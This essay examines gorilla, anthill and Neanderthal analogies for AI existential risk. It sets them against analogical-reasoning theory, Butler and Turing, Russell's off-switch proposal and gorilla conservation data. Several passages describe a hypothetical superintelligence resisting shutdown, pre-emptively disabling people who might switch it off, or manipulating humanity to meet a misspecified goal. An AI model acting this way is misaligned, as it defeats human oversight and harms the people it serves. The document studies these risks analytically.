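# Gorillas, ants and Neanderthals as analogies for humanity facing smarter AI

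## What the comparisons claim and how an analogy works

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often explain the danger by comparing humanity with gorillas, ants on a building site, or Neanderthals. Nobody has dealt with a machine that outdoes humans at nearly everything, but everyone knows of animals that live beside a more intelligent species. In these comparisons, the other species stands for humanity, and modern humans stand for the machine. Each one describes a different way of coming to harm, though speakers tend to treat them as interchangeable.

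Gorillas are much stronger than humans, yet their survival now depends more on human decisions than on anything gorillas do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others, use this to argue that people who build something more intelligent than themselves could come to depend on its decisions in the same way. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a well-known version of the anthill analogy in 2015, in which engineers build a dam and flood an ant colony that happens to be in the way. The engineers have nothing against the ants and gain nothing from drowning them, so the deaths are a side effect.

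People who say that "the AI does not hate you" usually add that your body contains atoms it could use for something else. In this argument, the machine destroys people to get resources that they are made of or need. The Neanderthals, close relatives of modern humans, died out roughly 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their lands. Writers mention them as an example of replacement, in which a rival takes over the place that another species used to fill.

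Ants that nested elsewhere would be safe from the engineers, but moving would not save people from a machine that had a use for their atoms. Gorillas can depend on humans completely and still do well if humans decide to protect them, but protection can't help a species that a rival has already replaced, as happened to the Neanderthals. Finding one of the four images convincing is therefore not yet a reason to believe the other three.

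### Superintelligence, misalignment and existential risk

The machine in these comparisons is usually a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that Bostrom defines as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains" (quoted by the science writer Robert Hart in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, 2017). Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term. A chess program does not qualify, because it can outperform humans in only one domain.

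A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers or the public would not endorse. It need not be hostile, or even defective by its own standards. In Bostrom's example, which Hart retells, a machine given the task of making as many paper clips as possible converts everything, including humanity, into paper clips. A machine could be superintelligent without being misaligned, or the reverse. One argument in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, a 2024 catalogue from a research project on the long-run effects of AI, requires both high competence and bad goals. In that argument, people build systems that pursue goals on their own, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems competent enough to gain the power to achieve those goals.

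An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI Impacts considers two similar outcomes, extinction and a future in which AI comes to "drastically limit human influence". The second outcome matters for the gorilla comparison because gorillas still exist. Somebody who fears ending up like them fears a loss of control, which could happen without extinction.

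Since Hart wrote in 2017, it has become harder to judge how far off such a machine is. He reported critics who noted that AI was effective only at specific tasks, such as driving or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks likened the fear of superintelligence to seeing a more efficient petrol engine and expecting warp drives. AI is no longer so specialised. A single language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text, can now write software, solve difficult mathematical problems and discuss almost any subject. Companies also run such models as agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, described a dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy. One team found that the model GPT-3 did quite well on analogy problems, and another found that GPT-3 and its successor GPT-4 did much worse than people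 on problems absent from their training data. Developers have since replaced both models several times, and findings about what models cannot do go out of date quickly. Even so, no existing system greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, so the superintelligence of the comparisons is still hypothetical.

### How an analogy carries a conclusion

An analogy uses a familiar case, the source, to understand an unfamiliar one, the target. In the gorilla comparison, the source is the relation between humans and gorillas, and the target is the relation between AI and humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument by analogy: the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target also has that feature or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty,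 and how much support it gets depends on which resemblances are relevant.

An analogy depends on which features two things share, not on how many. The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave the example that a battery is like a reservoir. Both store energy and release it to drive something else, and a listener who understands this ignores their differences in size, shape and substance. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, explained this by separating attributes, which belong to one thing (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between two or more things (the planet revolves around the sun). On her theory, people interpret an analogy by pairing up the objects in the two cases, discarding the attributes and trying to preserve the relations. So someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system infers that electrons revolve around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

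People also favor some relations over others. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass helps explain why the planets orbit the sun and not the reverse. Listeners carry the difference in mass over to the atom and ignore the difference in temperature. Gentner called this preference the systematicity principle, under which a relation is more likely to carry over if it belongs to a connected system, such as a chain of causes, than if it stands alone.

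Her example of a warm house in cold weather shows the whole procedure. Suppose someone explains the loss of heat by saying that heat is like water. The listener pairs water with heat, a vessel with the house, and the vessel's lid with the roof. The listener knows that the vessel contains the water and has a lid on top, and also that puncturing the vessel causes the water to flow out. The first fact only describes an arrangement in space, but the second is causal, so the listener carries the second across and concludes that a gap in the house causes heat to escape. The listener can then easily infer that closing the gaps will keep the house warmer.

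The inference is good, since sealing a draughty window does keep a house warmer. But the comparison would mislead a listener who concluded that a house without gaps loses no heat because a bucket without holes loses no water, since heat also passes through solid walls. A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that may block the conclusion from carrying over. The difference here does block it, because the conclusion assumes that heat, like water, escapes only through holes. Heat also differs from water in not being wet, but that does not affect either conclusion.

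Philosophers have disagreed about how strictly to apply the test. Mary Hesse held that an analogy fails if the target differs from the source in the source's essential properties or causes. By that standard, physicists had to stop comparing heat to a fluid when they discovered that the total quantity of heat, unlike that of a fluid, can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this rule too restrictive because what counts as essential varies with the argument. The householder with the draughty window can still think of heat as water, but the comparison fails in a physics argument that needs the total to stay constant.

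Gentner's theory mainly explains how people read an analogy, and a close match between two cases can still lead to a poor conclusion. One scientist reasoned that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars is very cold, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold works against life, so the closer match gives the weaker argument. Gentner warns in her 2025 account that inferences from an analogy "are not guaranteed to be correct" and that people must check them against what they know of the target. That check is weak for superintelligence, because so little is known about it.

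The philosopher Paul Bartha has proposed a more demanding procedure, which the encyclopedia also describes. The person making the argument must say what connects the known similarities to the further feature in the source, and must then have reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical disanalogy in the way. The general argument behind the gorilla comparison, the second species argument, is easy to lay out like this. AI Impacts gives it in four steps:

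1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior abilities to think and to coordinate.
2. If another "species" with abilities superior to those of humans appears, it will dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a "species".
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

Step 1 states the connection in the source, and step 2 applies it to the target. The argument does not depend on physical traits such as fur, or on whether a computer program is a species in the biological sense, which is presumably why AI Impacts puts "species" in quotation marks. A critic has to show that something other than these abilities gave humans their position, or that machines would lack whatever did.

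### Explaining, showing that something is possible, and arguing that it is likely

People can use the same comparison for different purposes, and much of the argument about the AI comparisons comes from not noticing this. A speaker who uses the anthill only to explain wants the listener to understand what it would mean for a powerful agent to cause deaths without malice. The explanation can succeed even if the claim is false. Explanatory analogies can still mislead people who start to reason from them. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the regular pattern of frequencies that a vibrating fork would produce. Quantum theory later explained that light in an entirely different way.

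A single real case can be enough to show that something is possible. Gorillas, for example, show that a physically stronger creature can come under the control of a cleverer one. The encyclopedia describes a slightly more ambitious version of this use, which it calls modal, where the person making the argument claims that an idea is worth taking seriously and investigating, without saying how probable it is. In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley noted that there is no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere, just as there would be no gravitational pull inside a hollow shell of matter. He suggested that electric force, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance. The comparison did not prove this, but it gave a reason to test this hypothesis out of a great many, and the hypothesis turned out to be right.

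Arguing that an outcome is likely takes much more. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds something to the probability of the conclusion, but no one has turned this into a workable rule. The philosopher Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets illustrates the difficulty. Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to suppose that they had inhabitants. Susan Stebbing, a twentieth-century logician, found the argument suggestive because Reid concluded so little. Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew almost nothing about the other properties that might matter.

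The AI comparisons can be read in the same two ways. On Stebbing's reading, the gorilla comparison is a fair reason to investigate the danger. On Mill's, we know too little to get a probability from it, and a speaker who wants one needs other evidence, such as how often greater intelligence has led to control over other species and how closely AI would resemble humans in whatever produced that control. Combining the comparisons doesn't help much. Several analogies strengthen an argument when they support the same conclusion, but the gorilla's dependence on humans and the ant's accidental drowning support different ones.

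### Butler in 1863 and Turing in 1951

The comparison of humans and machines with animal species is much older than electronic computers. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a satirical letter signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that develops as plants and animals do, with usefulness to humans taking the place of natural selection. He asked what sort of creature would succeed humanity in "the supremacy of the earth" and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

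Butler expected people to live on under the machines, dependent on them but rather comfortable. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Humans generally treat their domestic animals kindly, he argued, and machines would treat humans kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He recognized that this reason might not last, because machines might one day develop the means to reproduce without help. The letter ends with a deadpan demand for "war to the death" against every machine.

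The mathematician Alan Turing discussed this theme in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. If a machine can think, he said, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power "at strategic moments", humans would, as a species, feel "greatly humbled". He saw a similar danger and humiliation in the possibility that humans "might be superseded by the pig or the rat".

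In Turing's version the animal stands for the machine, whereas in the gorilla comparison it stands for humanity. He used it to show that humans could be overtaken. Hardly anyone would dispute in theory that another species might overtake humans, he said, but people have lived with pigs and rats for so long, without the animals' intelligence much increasing, that they no longer worry about it. He considered the machine more worrying because a rival animal would need several million years, whereas the machine, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium, a prospect he called "remote but not astronomically remote". In another talk from about the same year, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, he went further, saying that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the novel Butler developed from his letter. Turing did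 not say in either passage what would become of the people.

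## The gorilla problem and dependence on a more intelligent species

Stuart Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, gave the gorilla comparison its usual name, the gorilla problem, in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he recalls that around ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally began the line that led to humans. If gorillas could tell us how they feel about this, he thinks their opinion would be very negative, because their species has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." The gorilla problem is "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are.

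Bostrom (2014) made the same comparison five years earlier in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans owe their dominant position to their cleverer brains. The fate of gorillas "now depends more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves", and humanity's fate would similarly come to depend on the actions of a machine superintelligence.

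A fate that depends on humans can be good or bad, and neither Bostrom nor Russell claims that gorillas must die out. A 2014 discussion of Bostrom's book on the website of the radio station WUNC took the sentence this way, describing gorillas as dependent on human goodwill and caught between poachers and the people trying to preserve them. In a later chapter, Russell writes that gorillas, chimpanzees, whales and dolphins survive "only because we deign to allow it", and he mentions the species that humans have already wiped out as a worse case.

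Russell is less careful in conversation. In a 2020 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he said that humans are "in the process of destroying" chimpanzees, which is a claim about extinction. But he added that the ending was almost beside the point. Chimpanzees a few thousand years ago would have found it very hard to predict how the arrival of humans would end for them, he said, but they had reason to fear handing control of their surroundings to a species that did not care about them. His advice to humans was "let's not cede control to a more powerful species if we can help it".

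Russell's claim that people would depend on a superintelligence is easier to defend than a prediction of a particular disaster, but it is also less informative. Someone could accept it and still, without contradiction, expect the superintelligence to treat people well.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes what the dependent party lacks as power, which he defines as "the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others". Gorillas still have some power in this sense. They can choose where to nest and what to eat, and a silverback (a mature male) can drive off a rival. But they cannot stop people from clearing their forest, and the forest matters more to their survival than anything they can still decide.

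### The premises of the second species argument

The general argument behind both statements is the second species argument, which infers that AI would dominate humans from the fact that humans dominate other animals. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) expands on the steps in the project's short catalogue entry. Human dominance here means that humans usually get their way when they and other animals want to use the same land differently. The paper's conclusion is also graver than the entry's, since it holds that once a more capable "species" appears, humans lose their control over the future and most of the future's value is lost.

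Land is a good test of dominance because it is what wild animals most need from humans, and gorillas usually lose when people want their forest. Whether intelligence explains human power is a separate question, and some critics deny that it does.

The claim that AI will overtake humans is a forecast about technology, and gorillas provide no evidence for or against it. Some people think the forecast makes no sense. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, which is "cold comfort to the chimpanzees". The reply works, because a species can end up in control without being best at everything. But it doesn't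 establish which abilities matter, and a machine could be far better than people at mathematics without having them.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that a more capable "species" would take control from humans. Even if humans gained control through intelligence and machines will surpass them, humans might keep control, because a more capable machine might do as they ask. And even if humans lost control, the future might keep most of its value, because the machine might run things well. Ruling out either possibility requires a claim about what the machine will want. Gorillas can illustrate such a claim but cannot support it, because what humans want from gorillas is no guide to what a machine would want from humans.

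The AI researcher Richard Ngo included the missing condition in his 2020 version of the argument, which AI Impacts quotes. He predicted that AIs will eventually become better than humans at the kinds of task by which humans maintain control. If AIs "don't want to obey us", he wrote, humans could become only the second most powerful species on Earth and lose the ability to create a future worth having. His claim is weaker than the AI Impacts version, but better, because it makes clear that loss of control depends on disobedience as well as ability, and that the argument needs a separate reason to expect disobedience.

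The philosopher Joe Carlsmith claims less still. In his 2024 version, also on the AI Impacts page, he compares artificial general intelligences to a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and concludes "That's scary". He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, a story that makes a conclusion feel natural without proving it. When he has only two sentences to explain the risk from AI, he often says something like this, for example that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. Used this way, the comparison, like Priestley's, is a reason to investigate what such machines would want.

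### What has happened to gorillas

Gorillas are usually divided into two species and four subspecies. Three of the subspecies have well-documented histories, and they differ a good deal.

Mountain gorillas live in two areas of forest where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet. They almost went extinct in the 1980s, but conservation has brought them back to around 1,000, as Information Matters notes in a discussion of Russell's gorilla problem. That figure is based on censuses that found 604 animals in the Virunga volcanoes in 2015 and 2016 and 459 in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest in 2018, a total of 1,063. In 1981 surveyors had counted only about 250 in the Virungas. Poaching and forest clearing by farmers had caused the earlier decline. The recovery took daily patrols, the removal of snares, veterinary care and income from tourism. Most of the growth in the Virungas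 came in groups that were used to people and that staff visited every day.

Grauer's gorillas live further west, in the lowlands and hills of eastern Congo. Researchers put their number at about 17,000 in the mid-1990s, before the wars there. A survey published in 2016 estimated that only about 3,800 remained, and a later analysis that covered more of the forest raised the figure to about 6,800. Even by the higher figure, the population fell by more than half in about twenty years. Armed groups moved into the forests, people dug mines for tin ore and coltan, a mineral used in electronics, and hunters killed gorillas for meat to feed the miners and fighters. Congolese law forbade killing gorillas throughout, but in much of the region nobody could enforce it.

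Western lowland gorillas are by far the most numerous gorillas. Surveys across western equatorial Africa estimated that there were about 360,000 in 2013, more than researchers had expected, but that the population was falling by about 2.7 percent a year. At that rate it would halve in about 25 years. The main causes of the decline are Ebola and hunting, which logging roads make easier. Most of these gorillas live outside parks and reserves.

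The difference in intelligence between humans and gorillas is about the same in Rwanda as in Congo, so it cannot explain why one population grew while the others shrank. The explanation is mostly what people did. In one place governments and charities paid for patrols, and in another a war broke out and miners needed food. The gorillas behaved much the same in both places. This strongly supports Bostrom's sentence, because the fortunes of all three subspecies changed with human conduct. It does not support predicting either that the less intelligent species will die out or that it will be fine.

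Ebola is a partial exception, since no human decided that gorillas should catch it. Bostrom's claim leaves room for such influences, because he says only that the gorillas' fate depends more on humans than on gorillas. People can also do something about the disease, for instance by developing a vaccine that works in wild apes, whereas gorillas can do very little.

Humans never made one decision about Grauer's gorillas, though this is easy to miss when people talk about "humans" deciding the fate of "gorillas". Legislators in the capital wanted them alive, and park rangers died defending them, but hungry men with rifles shot them anyway. A species that depends on many agents needs all the dangerous ones to hold back. If several superintelligent machines existed, the goodwill of one might not be enough to protect humans unless it could restrain the others.

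### The reply that humans protect gorillas

People often respond to the comparison by saying that humans protect gorillas, which is partly true. Mountain gorillas are doing better than they were forty years ago, and people worked hard for that without gaining anything from it. This refutes the argument that gorillas show a more intelligent species always destroys a less intelligent one.

The reply that humans protect gorillas does not answer Russell and Bostrom's claim that the gorillas' fate depends on humans, because protection by humans is a form of that dependence. The reply also counts only the period since the 1980s, in which mountain gorillas have recovered. People had caused the decline before that, and the gorillas would not have needed saving in a world without humans.

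Humans also decide how protected gorillas live, and their reasons, though good, are always human ones. Governments set the park boundaries, and farmland begins right at the edge of the Virunga and Bwindi forests, so a growing gorilla population has nowhere to go. Around 1970 Rwanda gave a large part of its park to farmers who grew pyrethrum, a flower used in insecticides. The government now plans to enlarge the park again, which will be good for the gorillas, but they had no say in either decision. Rangers follow many of the groups every day, and vets sedate injured animals with darts and treat them. Tourists come close enough to pass on colds and other infections that can kill a gorilla, so the parks make them keep their distance.

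It is hard to know how much gorillas mind living on reserves run by humans. An animal that has never been outside the boundary may not miss what is there, and life with veterinary care and protection from poachers is probably better than life without them. Humans would mind more, because they make plans that run for generations and argue about how to govern themselves. Many would count it as a disaster if those arguments stopped having any effect. Under the definition of existential risk that includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, confining humans to a reserve would qualify even if the reserve were well run and the population healthy.

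Humans could also become dependent on machines that treat them well. Russell describes a future in which machines take over managing civilization and humans become "a race of lotus eaters, progressively enfeebled". Helpful machines might notice this and stand back so that people had to exert themselves. But exertion is tiring, he says, and short-sighted people might design the machines to be a little more helpful than the machines themselves thought wise. People could then end up unable to take control back, as gorillas are now, even though no one wished them harm.

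The reply also assumes that the stronger party will want to protect the weaker one. Humans protect gorillas because they find them impressive and moving, because gorillas are close relatives, and because they bring in money. Rwanda charges foreign visitors $1,500 for an hour with a gorilla family. Where fewer tourists go, as in most of the western lowland gorillas' range, the animals get less protection, though they are just as intelligent and just as closely related to humans. Protection depends on what humans value, and intelligence alone did not lead humans to value gorillas, since their ancestors were intelligent enough to hunt large animals long before anyone founded a national park.

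So the reply helps with AI only if machines would have some similar reason to value humans. Russell argued in his interview with Carroll that intelligence alone would not give them one. If a sufficiently intelligent machine automatically became beneficial to some species, he asked, why would it choose humans and not Antarctic krill, which are far more numerous? He said the connection between being good at making decisions and being good for humans "has to be designed in". The krill question does not prove that machines would be indifferent to people, since machines learn from human writing and work for human customers, and so have more contact with human values than with krill. But it rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects protection without saying where it would come from.

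Even a machine that valued humans might value the wrong thing about them. Conservationists mostly want a gorilla subspecies to survive, with enough animals and genetic variety to sustain itself. They do not try to give each gorilla what it wants, which would be hard to find out anyway. A machine with the same attitude to humanity could consider a population of several thousand people a success. People who say they would be content to be treated as gorillas are treated are probably imagining better treatment than gorillas get.

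### What Russell concludes

In *Human Compatible*, Russell did not take this as an argument for never building such machines. In *Defining Intelligence*, published in the online magazine Edge, he recalls that in 1994 he had no good understanding of why people would fail to control AI systems. He could see from the gorilla comparison that control was an issue, but not how it would be lost. He also thought the analogy inexact, since gorillas did not consciously design humans.

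He later explained the danger as the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got his wish, and starved. Similarly, people give a machine an objective that leaves out something they care about, and a capable machine achieves the objective by sacrificing what they left out. Talking to Carroll, he imagined telling a machine to return carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to its pre-industrial level. The simplest method would be to get rid of the humans who produce it. If the machine were also told not to kill anybody, it could run a social media campaign for decades to persuade people that having children is immoral, until humanity died out.

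Russell agrees that solving the gorilla problem by preventing superintelligence would require some limits on research. He thinks solving the King Midas problem would also solve the gorilla problem, by ensuring that superintelligence "is never in conflict with humans in the first place". Gorillas come to harm when humans want something that is bad for gorillas. If the machines wanted only what was good for humans, the difference in power would matter much less.

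Russell proposes that we stop giving machines fixed objectives. Instead, he says, a machine should pursue what humans prefer while being uncertain what that is, and should learn about it from what people say and do. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine is about to do something they don't want. It would also avoid changing parts of the world whose value to humans it does not know.

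The biggest difference from the gorillas' situation is the off switch. In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals had not "flicked the off switch to humanity", and put a hand to his throat to show where it was. He said they had reasons to, but humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligence would be much better at that. Russell proposes building a machine that would not want to avoid being switched off. Mathematical results partly support him, showing that a machine uncertain about human preferences never expects to do worse by letting a person switch it off. But these results hold for simplified models, and the incentive to allow this shrinks as the machine becomes more certain that it knows what people want. The incentive may also weaken if the machine decides that people are poor judges of their own interests, and Russell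 lists human irrationality among the unsolved problems.

Even a complete solution would protect people only from machines built according to it. Russell is "less sanguine" about enforcement, because somebody who wanted to take over the world could deploy a badly designed system, much as criminals now release malicious software. He notes that people in Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* deal with this by banning intelligent machines, and he hopes for something less drastic. In 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. The pause would be temporary, unlike the ban in *Erewhon*, but it would still limit AI research, and four years earlier he had hoped that better design would make such limits unnecessary.

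## The anthill under the highway and harm as a side effect

Gorillas usually come to harm or get protection because people want meat, farmland, income from tourists or the survival of the species. In the anthill comparison, the ants die because their nest is where people are building a highway, and nobody wants anything from the ants or for them.

### Versions of the image from 2015 to 2025

The earliest version with a firm date is Hawking's. UPI (2015) reported on 8 October that he had answered questions from Reddit users, including a teacher who wanted to know what to tell her students about AI. According to the Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, she wrote that people took his views for a belief in "Terminator-style 'Evil AI'". He replied that the real risk was competence, not malice. She was "probably not an evil ant-hater", he wrote, but if she were in charge of a hydroelectric project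 and there was an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". The passage reappeared almost word for word in his posthumous book, which the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* quotes.

The plot appeared earlier in Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979), in which aliens demolish the Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass. Hawking may not have been the first to apply the idea to AI, but the other well-known AI versions all came after his.

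*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (January 2016) replaced the dam in the anthill analogy with a motorway and added the claim that a wider gap in intelligence makes the more intelligent side more indifferent. People do not treat animals this way. They poison rats, but German law protects wood ants, which are far less intelligent.

In a 2016 TED talk, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris said that people often take some care with ants and step over them on the sidewalk. But when ants seriously conflict with a goal such as "constructing a building like this one", he said, "we annihilate them without a qualm" (Digitalcast transcript). He feared that machines might show people similar disregard, "whether they are conscious or not" (quoted in Davey 2016).

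Elon Musk gave the most quoted version of the ant analogy in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, which Musk promoted on Twitter in April 2018 (Ducharme, 2018, *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*). If humanity stood in the way of an AI's goal, he said, the AI would destroy humanity "as a matter of course without even thinking about it" (quoted in Fox Business, *Elon Musk*). He compared this to building a road: "we don't hate ants, we are just building a road, so goodbye anthill". In a later interview he called the analogy "a risk not a prediction".

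Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the comparison with animals in general rather than ants. In Tonje Hessen Schei's documentary *iHuman* (2019), he said that humans love animals but build highways between cities without "asking the animals for permission". Schei filmed him between 2016 and 2019, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, so he may have said this before Musk's film came out. The builders in his version care about the animals, unlike Musk's, but build the highway anyway.

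Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, used a skyscraper instead of a road in the analogy when Ezra Klein interviewed him in 2025. He said that people who build a skyscraper on an ant heap are "not trying to kill the ants". The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes the remark in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*.

### How harm comes about without malice

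All the speakers describe roughly the same sequence:

1. An agent has a goal, such as a road between two cities.
2. Pursuing the goal changes the surroundings, in this case by digging up the soil.
3. The welfare of whoever lives there has no place in the goal, or too small a place to affect the decision.
4. The agent is strong enough to go ahead.

The harm depends on all four conditions. A raised road might leave the colony alone, and so might an engineer who cared a lot about ants. A colony that could stop a bulldozer would be safe regardless of what the engineer thought of it.

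The anthill analogy gives no reason to expect that an AI's goals would leave people out. To support that claim, speakers need an argument about how people make AI. Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Yudkowsky, offers one on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He says developers grow these systems more than they craft them, and have very little ability to make them care about good things. If the systems end up with "weird alien drives" and become much smarter than people, he argues, they will rearrange the world to suit those drives. This argument is about training, and its strength doesn't depend on the analogy.

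Newport questions the assumed strength of the agent. He says Yudkowsky explains what a superintelligence would do to us without explaining how anyone would build one, and compares this to lecturing a conference on how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus before anyone knows how to clone it. Part of his evidence was that coding models in 2025 struggled with anything beyond simple demonstrations, and such models have improved a great deal since. But he is right that the anthill comparison takes the builder for granted. A commenter on his essay, who works on AI safety, answered that if thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and most of them expected to succeed sooner or later, somebody should be giving talks about fences. That seems a fair reply, though it relies on the experts' expectations rather than on the ant analogy.

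Indifference is also different from ignorance. An engineer who would gladly have moved the road still destroys the colony if they don't know it is there. A survey of the site would have saved that colony, but it wouldn't help the ants in Hawking's example, because the person in charge of the dam already knows about them.

The harm to the ants counts as a side effect because the road builder neither seeks it nor uses it. One test is whether the builder would have been worse off if the ants had never been there. The road builder would not have been, but someone who collected ants for food would be worse off without them, and a machine that used people's atoms as raw material would be worse off without people.

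A planner can destroy ant colonies without any malice toward ants. Suppose two routes for a road would bring the same benefit. Route A costs 100 and destroys 50 colonies, while Route B costs 101 and destroys none. A planner who gives colonies no weight chooses A, which saves 1. If the planner instead values each colony at *w*, the total cost of A is 100 + 50*w*, and B is the better choice whenever *w* is greater than 0.02.

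Somebody who hated ants would also take A, so we can't infer the planner's motive from the choice. We could if the costs were reversed, with the route through the colonies costing 101 and the route that spares them costing 100. The indifferent planner would then spare the ants to save money. A planner who counted each dead colony as a gain of 0.03 would value the destruction at 1.5 and pay the extra 1 for it. An indifferent agent is therefore safer than a hostile one when leaving others alone is also the cheapest option.

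But the planner has to care enough. If the costs are in millions of dollars, a weight of 0.02 is $20,000 per colony. Even a planner who put the high value of $1,000 on each colony would count only $50,000 of damage against a saving of $1 million, and would still take A. Sutskever's highway builders are like this. "The AI does not hate you" leaves open whether the AI is indifferent to you or mildly fond of you, and in this example both lead to the same result. The weight that would save the colonies is the extra cost of the detour divided by the number of colonies it spares, so the planner can care less about ants and still choose the detour if it is cheaper. How much a superintelligence would have to give up to spare humanity is a separate dispute.

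### What building does to ants

Construction kills many ants but makes almost no difference to ants as a group. In 2022 a team of ecologists combined hundreds of local surveys and estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants on Earth, or roughly 2.5 million for every person. Spread evenly over ice-free land, they would number about 150 million per square kilometre. A 100-kilometre highway with a cleared strip 50 metres wide covers 5 square kilometres. If building it killed every ant in the strip, about 750 million would die, which is fewer than one in 25 million of the world's ants. New colonies would soon settle on the verges.

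Even people trying to get rid of ants have had trouble. From 1957 until the late 1970s, the United States government tried to eradicate the red imported fire ant, which stings people and livestock, partly by dropping poisoned bait from aircraft. The ant now occupies more of the country than it did when the campaign began.

Comparing humanity to ants as a whole is generous, however, because humanity is one species and taxonomists have named more than 15,000 species of ants. Some of those live on only one island or in one patch of forest, where a single project could wipe them out. Humans are very widespread, though, and in that respect are more like the common garden ant than these local species.

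The fate of an anthill supports a prediction of local harm, such as the loss of a town. Musk extends it to the whole of humanity, but nothing that happens to ants under roads justifies that step. For its side effects to cause extinction, an agent would have to work on a far larger scale, perhaps covering nearly all the land. Starting from one 5-square-kilometre highway, the area would have to double 25 times to exceed the Earth's ice-free land surface. That could happen fairly quickly if the machines were building more machines, but a road builder has no reason to do it, because the job is finished when the road reaches the other city. The argument works only if the agent's goal is never finished or calls for enormous quantities of something.

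An agent could also harm everyone without covering much land, by changing a condition that everyone depends on. In the 1930s manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons as coolants because they did not burn and were not poisonous. Decades later, chemists found that these gases were thinning the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The side effect reached even ant colonies far from any refrigerator. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and they had a strong reason to, because ultraviolet light causes skin cancer in people. A machine does not get skin cancer, breathe or eat, so it could change the air or the climate a great deal before it had any selfish reason to stop. In this respect, it is more dangerous to people than road builders are to ants, because road builders need much the same air, water and temperatures as ants do.

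### Whether speaking, bargaining and resisting would help

Unlike ants, people can say what they want, offer something in return and organize a defense, but each of these would help only under certain conditions.

Being able to speak to an AI would help people if it was going to harm them out of ignorance. It would also help if the AI cared about people but was unsure what they wanted, which is the kind of machine Russell proposes building. It would not change the plans of an AI that knew people wanted to live and gave this no weight.

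Bargaining can work even with an indifferent agent. In the route example, the planner takes A to save 1, but would take B if the ants could offer 2 for doing so. People would likewise be safer as long as they had something useful to a machine that it could not more easily make or take. Machines now depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. Butler's machines looked after humans for the same reason, though he saw that this dependence might not last.

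Resistance works by making it less worthwhile to go ahead. If the colonies could do more than 1 unit of damage to the builders of route A, the builders would do better to choose route B. But resistance also gives an indifferent agent a reason to attack. People poison fire ants and mostly ignore the species that don't sting. A machine that expected people to switch it off or sabotage its work could decide to disable them first, and the harm would then be intentional. Speakers who use ants to explain indifference leave this out, because ants hardly ever threaten a dam.

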